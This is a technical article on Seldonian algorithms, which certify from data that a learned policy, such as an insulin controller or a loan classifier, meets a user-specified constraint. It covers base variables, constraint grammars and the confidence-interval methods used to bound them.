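# Certifying that a learned policy meets a constraint by estimating the constraint's component quantities

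## What it means to certify a learned policy from data

A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. For example, the controller in an insulin pump uses the wearer's blood sugar and the size of a meal to set the dose before the meal. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, or a machine learning algorithm can derive it from records of past treatment, which makes it a learned policy. People who deploy a learned policy want it to do its main job well, and they usually also want it to stay within some limit, such as no increase in how often dangerously low blood sugar occurs. Certifying the policy means showing from data, with a stated probability of error, that it stays within the limit.

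The limit applies to a controller's true rate of low-blood-sugar episodes, the fraction that an endless series of runs would show. A developer cannot observe this rate and must estimate it from a finite sample of runs under randomly varying conditions. Another sample would give a somewhat different fraction. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value with at least a stated probability over repeated draws of the data. If that probability is 95%, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way will contain the true value in the long run, although any single interval either contains it or does not.

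The limit is a constraint function, g, which assigns a number to every policy θ. By convention, a policy meets the constraint if g(θ) ≤ 0 and violates it if g(θ) > 0. If a developer wants a rate to stay at or below 2%, g is the rate minus 0.02.

### The guarantee

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, placed the requirement on the learning algorithm and not on any one policy. Write D for the whole data set, a for the algorithm, and a(D) for the policy that the algorithm returns when it runs on D. The user chooses g and a small error probability δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

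Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

An algorithm with this property is a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

All the randomness in that line comes from the data set D. Whether a given θ meets the constraint is a fixed fact, even when nobody knows it, so the probability that a particular policy is safe can only be 0 or 1. The returned policy varies because the data set does. Thomas and colleagues ask the reader to imagine collecting many complete data sets and running the algorithm on each one. With δ = 0.05, at most about 5 in 100 of those runs would return a policy that violates the constraint.

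*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) separates two easily confused probabilities. The constraint function g limits the chance that a policy causes harm, and δ limits the chance that an algorithm returns a policy whose chance of harm is too high. In an example from the 2019 paper, a neural network classifies tumours, and g is at most zero exactly when the network calls a malignant tumour benign no more than 0.1% of the time. A certified network can therefore still miss a tumour. Its certificate would be wrong only if its true miss rate were above 0.1%.

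Most constraints of practical interest limit an average or a rate in this way. Low blood sugar is a case in point, since no insulin treatment rules it out completely. A demand for certainty would leave the algorithm unable to act at all, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a lay account of the work, explains. In their insulin experiment Thomas and colleagues instead compared the new policy with the one already in use, θ0:

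g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ0] − E[r′(H) | θ].

Here E denotes an expected value (a long-run average), H is the record of one day of treatment, and −r′(H) is a score for how much low blood sugar that day contained. The constraint holds when the new policy's average score is no higher than the old one's. Users only need to recognise a bad day, not know which controller settings cause it.

The constraint above applies only to the average rate, so it would still hold if a new controller lowered the overall rate while raising it for children. A user who cares about children separately needs a separate constraint for them, with its own error probability. Each error probability covers only its own constraint, so with ten constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%.

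Sometimes the algorithm cannot certify any policy from the data, and it returns No Solution Found instead. The sample may be too small for the confidence the user asked for, or no policy may be able to meet all the user's requirements at once. Thomas and colleagues define g to be at most zero for this output, so that a refusal never counts as a violation. The 2017 text prints the opposite sign, which would make every refusal a failure. Refusal does little harm where an older policy can stay in service, as with an insulin controller. The framework may not fit where somebody must make a new decision regardless.

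Because refusals count as successes, an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found trivially satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee can also hold when every certificate the algorithm issues is wrong. Suppose δ is 0.05 and every policy the algorithm considers violates the constraint. The algorithm may then certify a policy on up to 5 data sets in 100, as long as it refuses on the rest. So δ limits how often the algorithm certifies a bad policy across all data sets, but not the share of certified policies that are bad, which also depends on how good the candidates were.

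Certification differs in kind from the more common practice of adding a penalty for bad behaviour to the quantity the algorithm maximises. A penalty needs a weight, and the right weight depends on facts the user does not have. In a synthetic hiring example, Thomas and colleagues showed in 2017 that half the right weight left the unwanted gap between two groups well above the limit, while double the right weight reduced accuracy unnecessarily. They could find the right weight only by drawing 1,000 fresh training sets. Even a heavy penalty applies only to the sample, which may misrepresent the population if it is small.

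In the insulin experiment, across 200 trials in a detailed simulator of human metabolism, an algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle, not a treatment.

Stricter guarantees require more data. On the synthetic hiring problem, with δ = 0.05, the strict algorithm needed around 300,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time. A variant that assumes averages of many samples follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true, needed around 10,000. Such algorithms are called quasi-Seldonian because their error probability holds only approximately.

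### From one expected value to several base variables

The first Seldonian algorithms could handle only a narrow class of constraints. For each data point, the user had to supply an unbiased estimate of g, meaning one that is correct on average over repeated draws. The algorithm averaged these estimates over data it had not used to choose the policy, added an allowance for sampling error, and accepted the policy if the total was at most zero. The designers required unbiased estimates because standard statistical bounds apply directly to their average.

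Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, writes the permitted form as

g(θ) = E[H | C] − τ,

where H now stands for something that one can compute from a single data point and the policy, C is a condition that picks out the relevant data points, and τ is a tolerance. A limit on the false-positive rate among women fits: C selects the women whose true label is negative, and H is 1 when the policy labels one of them positive.

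Constraints on the difference between two groups need a workaround. To compare prediction errors for men and women, the regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues pairs men with women in the data and treats the difference between the two errors in each pair as one estimate. The number of pairs cannot exceed the size of the smaller group, so with 900 men and 100 women, the algorithm leaves 800 men out of the comparison.

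Ratios break the scheme altogether. Giguere's main example is disparate impact, a principle in United States labour law under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. With A and B for the false-positive rates of women and men, he writes it as

g = 0.8 − min{A/B, B/A}.

Dividing an unbiased estimate of A by an unbiased estimate of B does not give an unbiased estimate of A/B. Suppose A is known to be 0.03, B is 0.05, and the estimate of B is 0.04 half the time and 0.06 the other half. The estimate of B is unbiased, but the estimated ratio is either 0.75 or 0.50, which averages 0.625, while the true ratio is 0.60. The problem is worse for single data points, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and the denominator is often zero.

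No estimator computed from n independent yes-or-no outcomes, each "yes" with probability B, is unbiased for 1/B, because its expected value is a polynomial in B of degree at most n and 1/B is not a polynomial. A user can sometimes remove the denominator by algebra, since A/B ≤ 0.9 and A − 0.9B ≤ 0 are equivalent when B is positive. But the user has to notice this, and the resulting difference still needs pairing.

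Giguere's remedy was to stop asking for an unbiased estimate of g and to ask only for estimates of its ingredients:

g(θ) = f(z1(θ), ..., zk(θ)).

Each z is a base variable, a quantity in the constraint that one can estimate from samples, such as a failure rate or the mean error within a group. The combining function f computes g from the base variables and may contain ratios, absolute values, minima and maxima. Disparate impact has two base variables, A and B, and f is the expression above. The older form is the special case with one base variable and f(z1) = z1 − τ.

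A user can type the formula much as it would appear on paper, and software reads it. Not every quantity in the formula needs an unbiased estimator. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on these algorithms, points out that the user can include any quantity for which they can compute a confidence interval.

The first step in certification is to compute a confidence interval for each base variable. The second is to propagate these intervals through f to find the largest value of g they allow, which is the high-confidence upper bound. The third is to accept the policy only if this bound is at most zero.

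Suppose a policy violates the constraint, so its true g is above zero, but it still passes. Its upper bound must then be below its true g, which can happen only if at least one interval does not contain its base variable. If the developer sets the intervals so that the chance of any such failure is at most δ, a violating policy passes with probability at most δ. This argument is valid only if the intervals come from data that was not used to choose the policy. The only requirement on f is a correct way to find its largest value over the intervals.

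### Where the idea came from

Thomas and colleagues published the general framework in 2017, with the single-expected-value restriction. A revised version, published in *Science* in 2019, added a classification algorithm that let users type an equation in terms of common error rates. UMass Amherst credits this interface to Stephen Giguere, a co-author of the *Science* paper, and refers readers to Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) for the details. Their paper, *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, introduced RobinHood, an algorithm that learns a policy for one-step decisions from logged data. They proved that the probability of RobinHood returning an unfair policy is at most a limit set by the user, and tested it on tutoring, loan approval and the prediction of repeat offending.

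*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's trial-and-error search and high-probability guarantee make it hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data sets, and that its performance may suffer. Thomas and colleagues had already named the amount of computation the search requires as a possible concern for very large data sets.

A year before the NeurIPS paper, separate work in robotics used a similar construction. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) also bounded the parts of a safety requirement and carried the bounds through a formula, but they wanted the requirement to hold in every simulated environment, not just on average.

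### A running example

Take an insulin controller that is already in use and a newly learned one that might replace it. The developer will accept the new controller only if its rate of low-blood-sugar episodes is at most 0.9 times the current controller's rate. Let p_new and p_cur be the probabilities that a run contains an episode under the new and the current controller. These are the two base variables, and the constraint function is

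g = p_new − 0.9 p_cur.

The developer runs each controller in 2,000 independent simulations. An episode occurs in 60 of the new controller's runs and 100 of the current one's. The example and its numbers are invented.

An early Seldonian algorithm could have handled this constraint by pairing each run of one controller with a run of the other, but it could not have handled the same requirement written as p_new/p_cur − 0.9 ≤ 0. With base variables, the developer can write the requirement either way.

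Putting the sample rates of 3% and 5% into the formula gives 0.03 − 0.045 = −0.015. This is an estimate of g, not an upper bound on it. The new controller's true rate may be higher than 3%, and the current one's may be lower than 5%. Either error alone would make the estimate too low, and both can occur in the same pair of samples.

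## Writing a constraint as base variables and a combining function

Requirements usually start as sentences, such as "the new controller must cause less low blood sugar than the old one". To compute g, a developer has to decide what to count, over which data points, and what to compare the result with. The running example counts runs with at least one episode, includes every run, and compares the new controller's rate with 0.9 times the current one's. This treats a run with one ten-minute episode the same as a run with one three-hour episode, so a developer who cares about duration should instead average the minutes of low blood sugar per run.

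### Base variables as conditional averages

Giguere gives each base variable the form that early Seldonian algorithms required of the whole constraint, an average under a condition:

z_j(θ) = E[h_j(Z, θ) | c_j(Z, θ)].

Capital Z is one data point, such as the record of one run or one loan applicant. The software estimates the base variable by averaging h_j over the data points that meet condition c_j. If h_j can only be 0 or 1, the base variable is a rate.

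Moving the condition from c into h changes what is measured. Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loan applicants, and a false positive means approving someone who would not repay. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 are women who would not repay, and the model approves 10 of them. The false-positive rate among women is 10/50, or 20%. If the user leaves out c and sets h to 1 for every woman whom the model wrongly approves, the result is 10/1,000, or 1%, which would pass a 5% limit meant for the false-positive rate. The correct rate is also estimated from only 50 applicants instead of 1,000.

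### The two grammars

The user types the constraint as a line of text. Giguere uses two grammars, which are sets of rules that define which lines are valid and how the software breaks them into parts. The expression grammar covers the combining function f. It accepts numbers, base variables, the four arithmetic operations, negation, absolute values, minima, maxima and parentheses. Its rules build sums out of products, so multiplication is done before addition, as in ordinary arithmetic.

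The other grammar covers the base variables, which are leaves of the parse tree. Each is an expected value, written E[...] or, with a condition, E[... | ...]. Inside the brackets, the user can do arithmetic on named variables, such as Y for the true label and Yp for the model's prediction. The user can also compare them with =, ≤ or ≥ and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The software counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so E[Yp = 1 | Y = 0] is a false-positive rate. The software reports an error if a variable name is not on the list.

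Operations inside the brackets apply to each data point, and operations outside apply to the averages. Suppose half of a model's predictions are one unit too high and the other half one unit too low. Then E[|Y − Yp|], the average size of an error, is 1, but |E[Y − Yp]|, the size of the average error, is 0. A limit on the second would allow large errors if they cancel out.

### From a string to a tree

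Suppose the bank wants the approval rates of men and women to differ by at most 15 percentage points. This kind of requirement is called demographic parity. Let Yp be 1 for an approval, M be 1 for men and F be 1 for women. The constraint function is

g = |E[Yp | M = 1] − E[Yp | F = 1]| − 0.15.

A program called a parser turns this line into a tree. The last operation, subtracting 0.15, goes at the top. One branch below it ends in the constant 0.15, and the other leads to the absolute value. The inner subtraction is below the absolute value, and the two expected values are below that. The expression grammar treats these expected values as plain text, so the software then parses each one with the leaf grammar. In the one for men, it finds h = Yp and the condition M = 1.

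```
                 −
               /   \
           abs      0.15
            |
            −
          /   \
E[Yp | M = 1]  E[Yp | F = 1]
```

The software evaluates g from the leaves of the tree upwards. With approval rates of 62% for men and 50% for women, the inner subtraction gives 0.12, the absolute value leaves it unchanged, and the top node gives −0.03, so the constraint holds. The software later propagates confidence intervals through the tree in the same order.

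Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, present a set of Python libraries for training models with Seldonian algorithms. In the Toolkit, the user writes the same constraint as

`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

PR is the positive rate, the share of cases that the model labels positive, which here means approvals. It is one of the Toolkit's built-in measure functions, which take the place of h. The filter `[M]` takes the place of c. A filter with two entries, such as `[F,R1]`, selects people who belong to both groups.

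According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, the constraint strings `Mean_Squared_Error <= 4.0`, `4.0 >= Mean_Squared_Error` and `Mean_Squared_Error - 4.0` are equivalent, because the software moves everything to one side and requires the result to be at most zero. A string with two inequality signs, or with a strict one, causes an error.

Built-in names save the user from writing out expected values, but they limit the choice of base variables. Developers can add their own measure functions. If a quantity is not an average or needs a different kind of interval, they can write a "custom base node", a leaf with its own method for computing bounds.

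### Caps and comparisons between policies

The simplest constraint caps one rate. For example, a limit of 4% becomes g = p_new − 0.04. A minimum reverses the signs, so a true-positive rate of at least 0.88 becomes g = 0.88 − TPR.

For learned controllers, the Toolkit provides the measure function `J_pi_new`, the new policy's average reward, so a user can require `J_pi_new >= 0.5`. The reward is the score that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes treatment, the reward penalises both high and low blood sugar, with heavier penalties for low. A controller could therefore meet a minimum average reward while causing more low blood sugar, if it reduced high blood sugar by enough. A user who wants to limit low blood sugar needs a base variable that measures only that.

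Comparing two policies requires one base variable for each. In the running example, Z is a run together with the name of the controller that produced it, and h is 1 if the run contains an episode. The condition for p_new selects the new controller's runs, and the condition for p_cur selects the current controller's. The Toolkit's filters work only for supervised learning, where a model predicts labels, so a developer would have to define these two rates as custom base variables.

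A comparison is only as strict as its baseline. If the current controller caused episodes in 20% of runs, g = p_new − 0.9 p_cur would accept a new one with a rate of 18%. The developer can combine the comparison with a cap:

g = max{p_new − 0.9 p_cur, p_new − 0.04}.

The larger of two numbers is at most zero only if both are, so this g requires the new controller to satisfy both conditions, and a single δ covers the pair. At the sample rates of 3% and 5%, the two terms are −0.015 and −0.01, so the estimate of g is −0.01. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would require only one of the conditions, which can be useful when the current controller's rate is already so low that a further 10% cut would be hard to demonstrate.

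### Differences and ratios between groups

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* lists five common definitions of fairness between two groups, with the tolerances that Thomas and colleagues used when predicting students' grades. FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates.

| Definition | What it compares | Constraint function g |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Positive rates | abs(PR_M − PR_F) − 0.2 |
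| Equal opportunity | False-negative rates | abs(FNR_M − FNR_F) − 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rates | abs(FPR_M − FPR_F) − 0.2 |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates | abs(FNR_M − FNR_F) + abs(FPR_M − FPR_F) − 0.35 |
| Disparate impact | Positive rates, as a ratio | 0.8 − min(PR_M/PR_F, PR_F/PR_M) |

Even specialists get these formulas wrong. *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, an appendix to the RobinHood paper, gives equalised odds as

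g = |FPR_F − TPR_M| + |FPR_M − TPR_F| − ε,

where ε is the tolerance. This compares one group's false-positive rate with the other group's true-positive rate. A perfect classifier has a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 1 in both groups, so its g is 2 − ε and it fails. A model that approves people by coin toss has rates of 0.5 throughout and passes. Giguere's dissertation swaps the formulas for equal opportunity and predictive equality. Software would accept any of these formulas, and the resulting certificates would be statistically valid for the wrong requirement.

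Differences and ratios can lead to opposite verdicts. Approval rates of 2% and 10% are 8 points apart, within the 20-point tolerance for demographic parity, but their ratio is 0.2. When outcomes are rare, a limit on the difference may therefore allow one group's rate to be several times the other's.

The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as positive. In the loan example in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D*, a positive prediction means the applicant is a high credit risk, so the constraint compares rates of unfavourable decisions. If the model labels 5% of men and 10% of women as high risk, the ratio of those rates is 0.5, which fails the 80% rule. The ratio of the low-risk rates, 90% to 95%, is about 0.95, which passes.

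The algebra that removes the denominator from a single ratio also works for the 80% rule. Let p1 and p2 be the two rates, both positive. The smaller of two ratios is at least 0.8 exactly when both are, so min(p1/p2, p2/p1) ≥ 0.8 means that p1/p2 ≥ 0.8 and p2/p1 ≥ 0.8. Multiplying each inequality by its denominator gives two linear constraints:

0.8 p2 − p1 ≤ 0 and 0.8 p1 − p2 ≤ 0.

Rewriting p1/p2 ≥ 0.8 as 0.8 p2 − p1 ≤ 0 does not by itself make a policy easier to certify. Suppose the confidence interval for p1 runs from 0.46 to 0.54 and the one for p2 from 0.50 to 0.58. The lowest possible value of p1/p2 is 0.46/0.58, or about 0.793, so the policy fails the ratio form. The highest possible value of 0.8 p2 − p1 is 0.8 × 0.58 − 0.46 = 0.004, so the policy fails the linear form too. The two forms always give the same decision when the intervals are the same, because a policy passes either one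 exactly when the lower end of p1's interval is at least 0.8 times the upper end of p2's. The same holds with p1 and p2 exchanged.

The linear form helps only if the developer estimates the combination 0.8 p2 − p1 directly and computes one interval for it. Separate intervals allow for p1 being at its lowest while p2 is at its highest, which is unlikely when the two samples are independent. In the example, the estimate of the combination is 0.8 × 0.54 − 0.50 = −0.068. Separate intervals add 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.072, giving an upper bound of 0.004. If the sample averages follow a bell curve, a direct interval at the same confidence level adds only √(0.04² + 0.032²), or about 0.051, giving an upper bound of about −0.017. The other linear constraint is well within its limit, so the policy passes.

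### Requirements outside the grammar

Giguere's leaf grammar does not allow one expected value inside another. A user might need the variance to limit how much blood sugar fluctuates, but this rule excludes its usual formula, E[(X − E[X])²]. The variance also equals E[X²] − E[X]², which uses two ordinary base variables, E[X²] and E[X]. A limit of s on the standard deviation can be written as a limit of s² on the variance.

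Expanding the variance this way loosens the bound. Suppose the intervals are 0.28 to 0.32 for E[X²] and 0.48 to 0.52 for E[X]. The estimated variance is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, but the upper bound is 0.32 − 0.48², or about 0.09, because the software treats the two averages as unrelated. Some nested averages, such as the mean absolute deviation E[|X − E[X]|], cannot be expanded this way.

Other quantities work better as leaves with their own intervals. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fixed share of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of days. An average over all days beyond a fixed cut-off would be an ordinary base variable, but the cut-off for the worst 5% is unknown and changes with the policy. Giguere thinks his interface can technically express CVaR, but he suggests a special leaf with an interval designed for it. He suggests the same for entropy, a measure of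 how unpredictable an outcome is.

Functions missing from the expression grammar are often easy to add. The RobinHood appendix notes that interval methods also work for functions that only rise or only fall, because the ends of the input interval give the ends of the output interval. The reference page for the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree* class lists logarithms and powers. Requirements on the order of events within a run, such as recovery within an hour of every episode, need no new operation if a program can check the run and return 0 or 1.

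Some harms are easy to recognise but hard to define. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger, and note that users without special training would struggle to write a formula that rules this out. UMass Amherst describes an alternative in which the user labels each outcome 1 if it contains something undesirable and 0 otherwise. The label then serves as h, and its expected value is the probability of an undesirable outcome. The constraint can compare this probability with a fixed limit or with the probability of an undesirable outcome under the current policy.

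The labeling work depends on the task. For a controller, the user labels the recorded runs. For a classifier, the user may have to label every possible prediction for every data point. A model that predicts a number has infinitely many possible predictions, so the user must supply a function that assigns the labels, which again means writing a rule. The user may also overlook some harm when labeling, and a run with an unnoticed injury then counts as safe.

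### Meeting the formula and meeting the need

One reviewer of the RobinHood paper by Metevier and colleagues objected to its claim that the algorithm returns "fair solutions". The reviewer argued that fairness depends on more than the model's statistics, including how people built the model and the context in which they use it. Metevier and colleagues accepted the criticism and replied that RobinHood ensures only that the user's constraints hold, and that users are responsible for choosing a g that captures fairness in their application. The Toolkit's loan tutorial also warns that its definitions may not be the right ones to use in reality.

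The reply describes the guarantee correctly, but the user still has a task that the statistics cannot check. Working out g by hand for a few policies that obviously meet or violate the constraint would catch some mistakes. For example, doing this for a perfect classifier reveals the error in the appendix's formula for equalised odds.

The same reviewer pointed out that some definitions of fairness conflict. If a share b of a group's applicants would repay, the group's approval rate is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the group's true-positive and false-positive rates. If men and women have the same TPR and FPR but different b, their approval rates differ by (b_M − b_F)(TPR − FPR). Exact demographic parity and exact equalised odds can then both hold only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the model's approvals carry no information about who will repay.

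Metevier and colleagues answered that RobinHood returns No Solution Found when constraints conflict. But a coin toss satisfies both of these constraints, and another reviewer asked whether the algorithm should return a uniformly random policy instead. Such a policy may pass if the algorithm can choose it. Users can avoid certifying a useless model by adding a minimum accuracy as a constraint.

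## Bounding each base variable from the policy's own runs

The simplest case is a policy that the developer can run, in a simulator or in a supervised trial. Each run gives one number, such as the minutes of low blood sugar, or 1 if the run contains an episode of low blood sugar and 0 if not. The base variable is the true mean μ of this number. The developer computes a bound on μ from n runs with average X̄, and this bound is wrong with probability at most α.

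In the running example, g = p_new − 0.9 p_cur is largest when p_new is high and p_cur is low, so the developer needs only an upper bound on p_new and a lower bound on p_cur. If the developer splits an overall error probability of 5% equally between the two bounds, each has α = 0.025.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, applies to independent outcomes that lie in a known range from a to b:

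μ ≤ X̄ + (b − a) √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

The lower bound subtracts the same margin. A rate lies between 0 and 1, so with 2,000 runs and α = 0.025 the margin is √(3.689/4,000), or about 0.0304. The sample rates are 0.03 for p_new and 0.05 for p_cur, so the upper bound on p_new is 0.0604 and the lower bound on p_cur is 0.0196.

The inequality holds at every sample size and for every distribution within the range, but the bounds are wide. The margin depends only on n, α and the range, so it has to be large enough for the most variable case, a rate of one half, even when the actual rate is 3% and varies much less from sample to sample. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

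A useful test of a mean requires some limit on the outcomes. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage. Suppose a test wrongly rejects a claim about a mean with probability at most α, for every distribution with a finite mean. Then it also rejects the claim with probability at most α when the claim is false, so the test is useless. This happens because a rare, enormous outcome can change the mean without appearing in the sample. If 1 run in 100,000 causes a loss of 1,000,000, such runs add 10 to the average loss, but 98% of samples of 2,000 runs contain none of them.

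An upper bound on average harm requires knowing the largest possible harm. Minutes of low blood sugar in a day cannot exceed 1,440, but a financial loss may have no such limit.

### Student's t and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a programming tutorial, uses a bound based on Student's t distribution:

μ ≤ X̄ + t s/√n.

Here s is the sample standard deviation, and t is the 1 − α quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the running example, t is about 1.96, and the bounds are 0.0375 for p_new and 0.0404 for p_cur. The margin for p_new is about a quarter of Hoeffding's, so Hoeffding's inequality would need about 16 times as many runs to match it.

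The formula assumes that X̄ follows a normal distribution over repeated samples. For most data this is only approximately true, and only when n is large, so an algorithm that relies on this bound is only quasi-Seldonian. So is one that uses the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing samples from the existing data.

Thomas and colleagues defend such algorithms by noting that high-risk medical research uses the same approximations. They also warn that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and ask designers to state them.

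The approximation can fail badly on skewed data, where most runs give zero and a few give a large value. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.15% of runs and the developer makes 2,000 runs. The expected number of harmful runs is 3, but about one sample in five contains at most one. In those samples the t bound is at most 0.148%, which is below the true rate, so the bound fails in about 20% of samples when it should fail in at most 2.5%.

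Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, computed how often nine kinds of interval contain the true mean for 3,321 distributions whose outcomes are 0, ½ or 1. The t interval should contain the mean 95% of the time, but in the worst case it did so only 6% of the time with 5 samples, 12% with 10 and 31% with 30. These figures fit a distribution in which 79 outcomes in 80 have the same value. Five samples from it have a 6% chance of including the rare value. If they don't include it, the sample standard deviation s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single wrong number.

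The comparison with medicine is therefore weak support for t bounds on rare harms, because rarity is what makes the data skewed.

### The exact binomial interval

Yes-or-no outcomes need no approximation, because the number of harmful runs follows a known distribution, the binomial. Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934. If x of n runs are harmful, their upper bound is the rate p that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summing over k = 0, ..., x.

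The upper bound is the rate at which a count of x or lower has probability α. Any higher rate would make such a low count less likely. The lower bound is the rate at which a count of x or higher has probability α. Software computes the upper bound as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, and the lower bound as the α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1.

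With 60 episodes in 2,000 runs, the upper bound on p_new is 0.0384. With 100 episodes, the lower bound on p_cur is 0.0409. The corresponding t bounds are both lower. The t interval is symmetric around the sample rate, so for a rare event its upper bound is too low and its lower bound is lower than necessary.

The exact interval is valid at every sample size. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) notes that some statisticians consider it wasteful. Counts are whole numbers, so the actual error probability is usually somewhat below α. With thousands of runs and dozens of events, this makes the interval only slightly wider than necessary.

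### Intervals for averages that are not rates

The binomial distribution does not apply to average minutes of low blood sugar. An empirical Bernstein bound allows for the spread of the data and still holds at every sample size. The version by Maurer and Pontil (2009), for independent outcomes between 0 and 1, is

μ ≤ X̄ + √(2V ln(2/α) / n) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. The last term protects against samples whose variance happens to be too low. In the running example, the bounds are 0.0464 and 0.0305, which are tighter than Hoeffding's but looser than the exact ones.

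This formula needs a lot of data. In Abraham's comparison, the average interval at 10 samples was the whole range from 0 to 1. At 30 samples, its average width was 0.85, compared with 0.47 for Hoeffding's interval.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derived a tighter empirical Bernstein interval. For large n, the margin of their two-sided 95% interval is 2.72 standard errors, compared with 2.96 for Maurer and Pontil's interval and 1.96 for the bell-curve interval. Their interval therefore remains 39% wider than the bell-curve interval however much data the developer collects.

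Their betting intervals do better. To test whether the true mean could be as high as m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that it is lower. A run with outcome X multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(m − X),

where λ sets the size of the bet and is small enough that the money never becomes negative. If the true mean is m or higher, the gambler cannot expect to gain. The chance of finishing with at least 40 units is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, by a basic result called Markov's inequality. A final sum of 40 or more therefore rules out m. The upper bound is the point above which the game rules out every value.

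Suppose the developer fixes λ = 0.35 before seeing the data on the new controller. For m = 0.045, each run without an episode multiplies the gambler's money by about 1.016, and each run with one multiplies it by about 0.666. After 1,940 runs without an episode and 60 with one, the gambler has about 367 units, which rules out 0.045. For m = 0.04, the gambler ends with only about 11 units, so 0.04 remains possible. The upper bound for the new controller is 0.0418. The opposite bet with the same λ gives a lower bound of 0.0378 on p_cur.

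Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bet, λ, before each run. It may depend on the outcomes of earlier runs but not on the outcome of the run being bet on. A poor bet widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. Because the result can depend on the order of the runs, the developer must not choose the order after seeing the outcomes.

The betting method works if the outcomes lie in a known range and each run has the same expected outcome, whatever happened in earlier runs. The runs do not have to be independent.

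Voráček and Orabona improved the bets by recalculating them from the number of runs left and the money the gambler still needs, and by stopping once they reach the target. When they applied this to Hoeffding's method, the interval was never wider than the original on the same data.

### Improvements in 2026

In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a test that leads to an interval for the mean of any outcome with a known range, but he could not prove that the test was valid. Vlassis and Thomas proved that it is valid in July 2026, in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*.

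To compute Gaffke's upper bound, we take the n real outcomes and add an imaginary one at the top of the range. We then average the n + 1 numbers using random weights that sum to one, with every combination of weights equally likely. The upper bound is the 1 − α quantile of this random average. The lower bound uses an imaginary outcome at the bottom of the range instead. For yes-or-no data, the result is exactly the Clopper–Pearson interval.

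In Abraham's comparison, Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those that achieved their nominal coverage. It was 17 to 20% shorter than the betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and, at 30 samples, only about 7% wider than the t interval. Abraham's software computes it in less than a millisecond.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) proved in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that the interval's width approaches that of the bell-curve interval as n grows. They also showed that a better interval exists in principle, but the improvements they could construct made little difference in typical applications.

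Gaffke's interval requires independent outcomes. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) develops a betting interval that does not require independence. For independent runs from a single distribution, its width approaches that of the bell-curve interval, unlike the widths of earlier betting intervals. In the paper's simulations, it was about as narrow as Gaffke's. A version with an added random draw was narrower than both, but its guarantee would fail if a developer who disliked the verdict drew again.

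These results weaken the case for quasi-Seldonian algorithms. A developer with independent runs and a known range can now get a strict guarantee with only slightly wider bounds. Without a known range, the t bound can still be computed, but its guarantee depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption.

The table gives the bounds for the running example.

| Interval | Holds at every sample size? | Upper bound on p_new | Lower bound on p_cur |
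|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Yes | 0.0604 | 0.0196 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | Yes | 0.0464 | 0.0305 |
| Betting with λ fixed at 0.35 | Yes | 0.0418 | 0.0378 |
| Exact binomial, same as Gaffke | Yes | 0.0384 | 0.0409 |
| Student's t | No | 0.0375 | 0.0404 |

The developer has to choose the interval before seeing the data, because an error in any of the five could make the most favourable one wrong. For rates, the exact binomial interval is the natural choice.

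### Conditions that leave few runs

If a base variable has a condition, as in Giguere's notation, only the runs that meet the condition count towards n. Suppose 100 of the new controller's 2,000 runs simulate children, and 3 of those contain an episode. The sample rate is 3%, the same as for all runs, but the exact upper bound rises from 3.8% to 8.5%, and Hoeffding's bound is 16.6%. Using n = 2,000 for the children's rate would make the bound far too tight.

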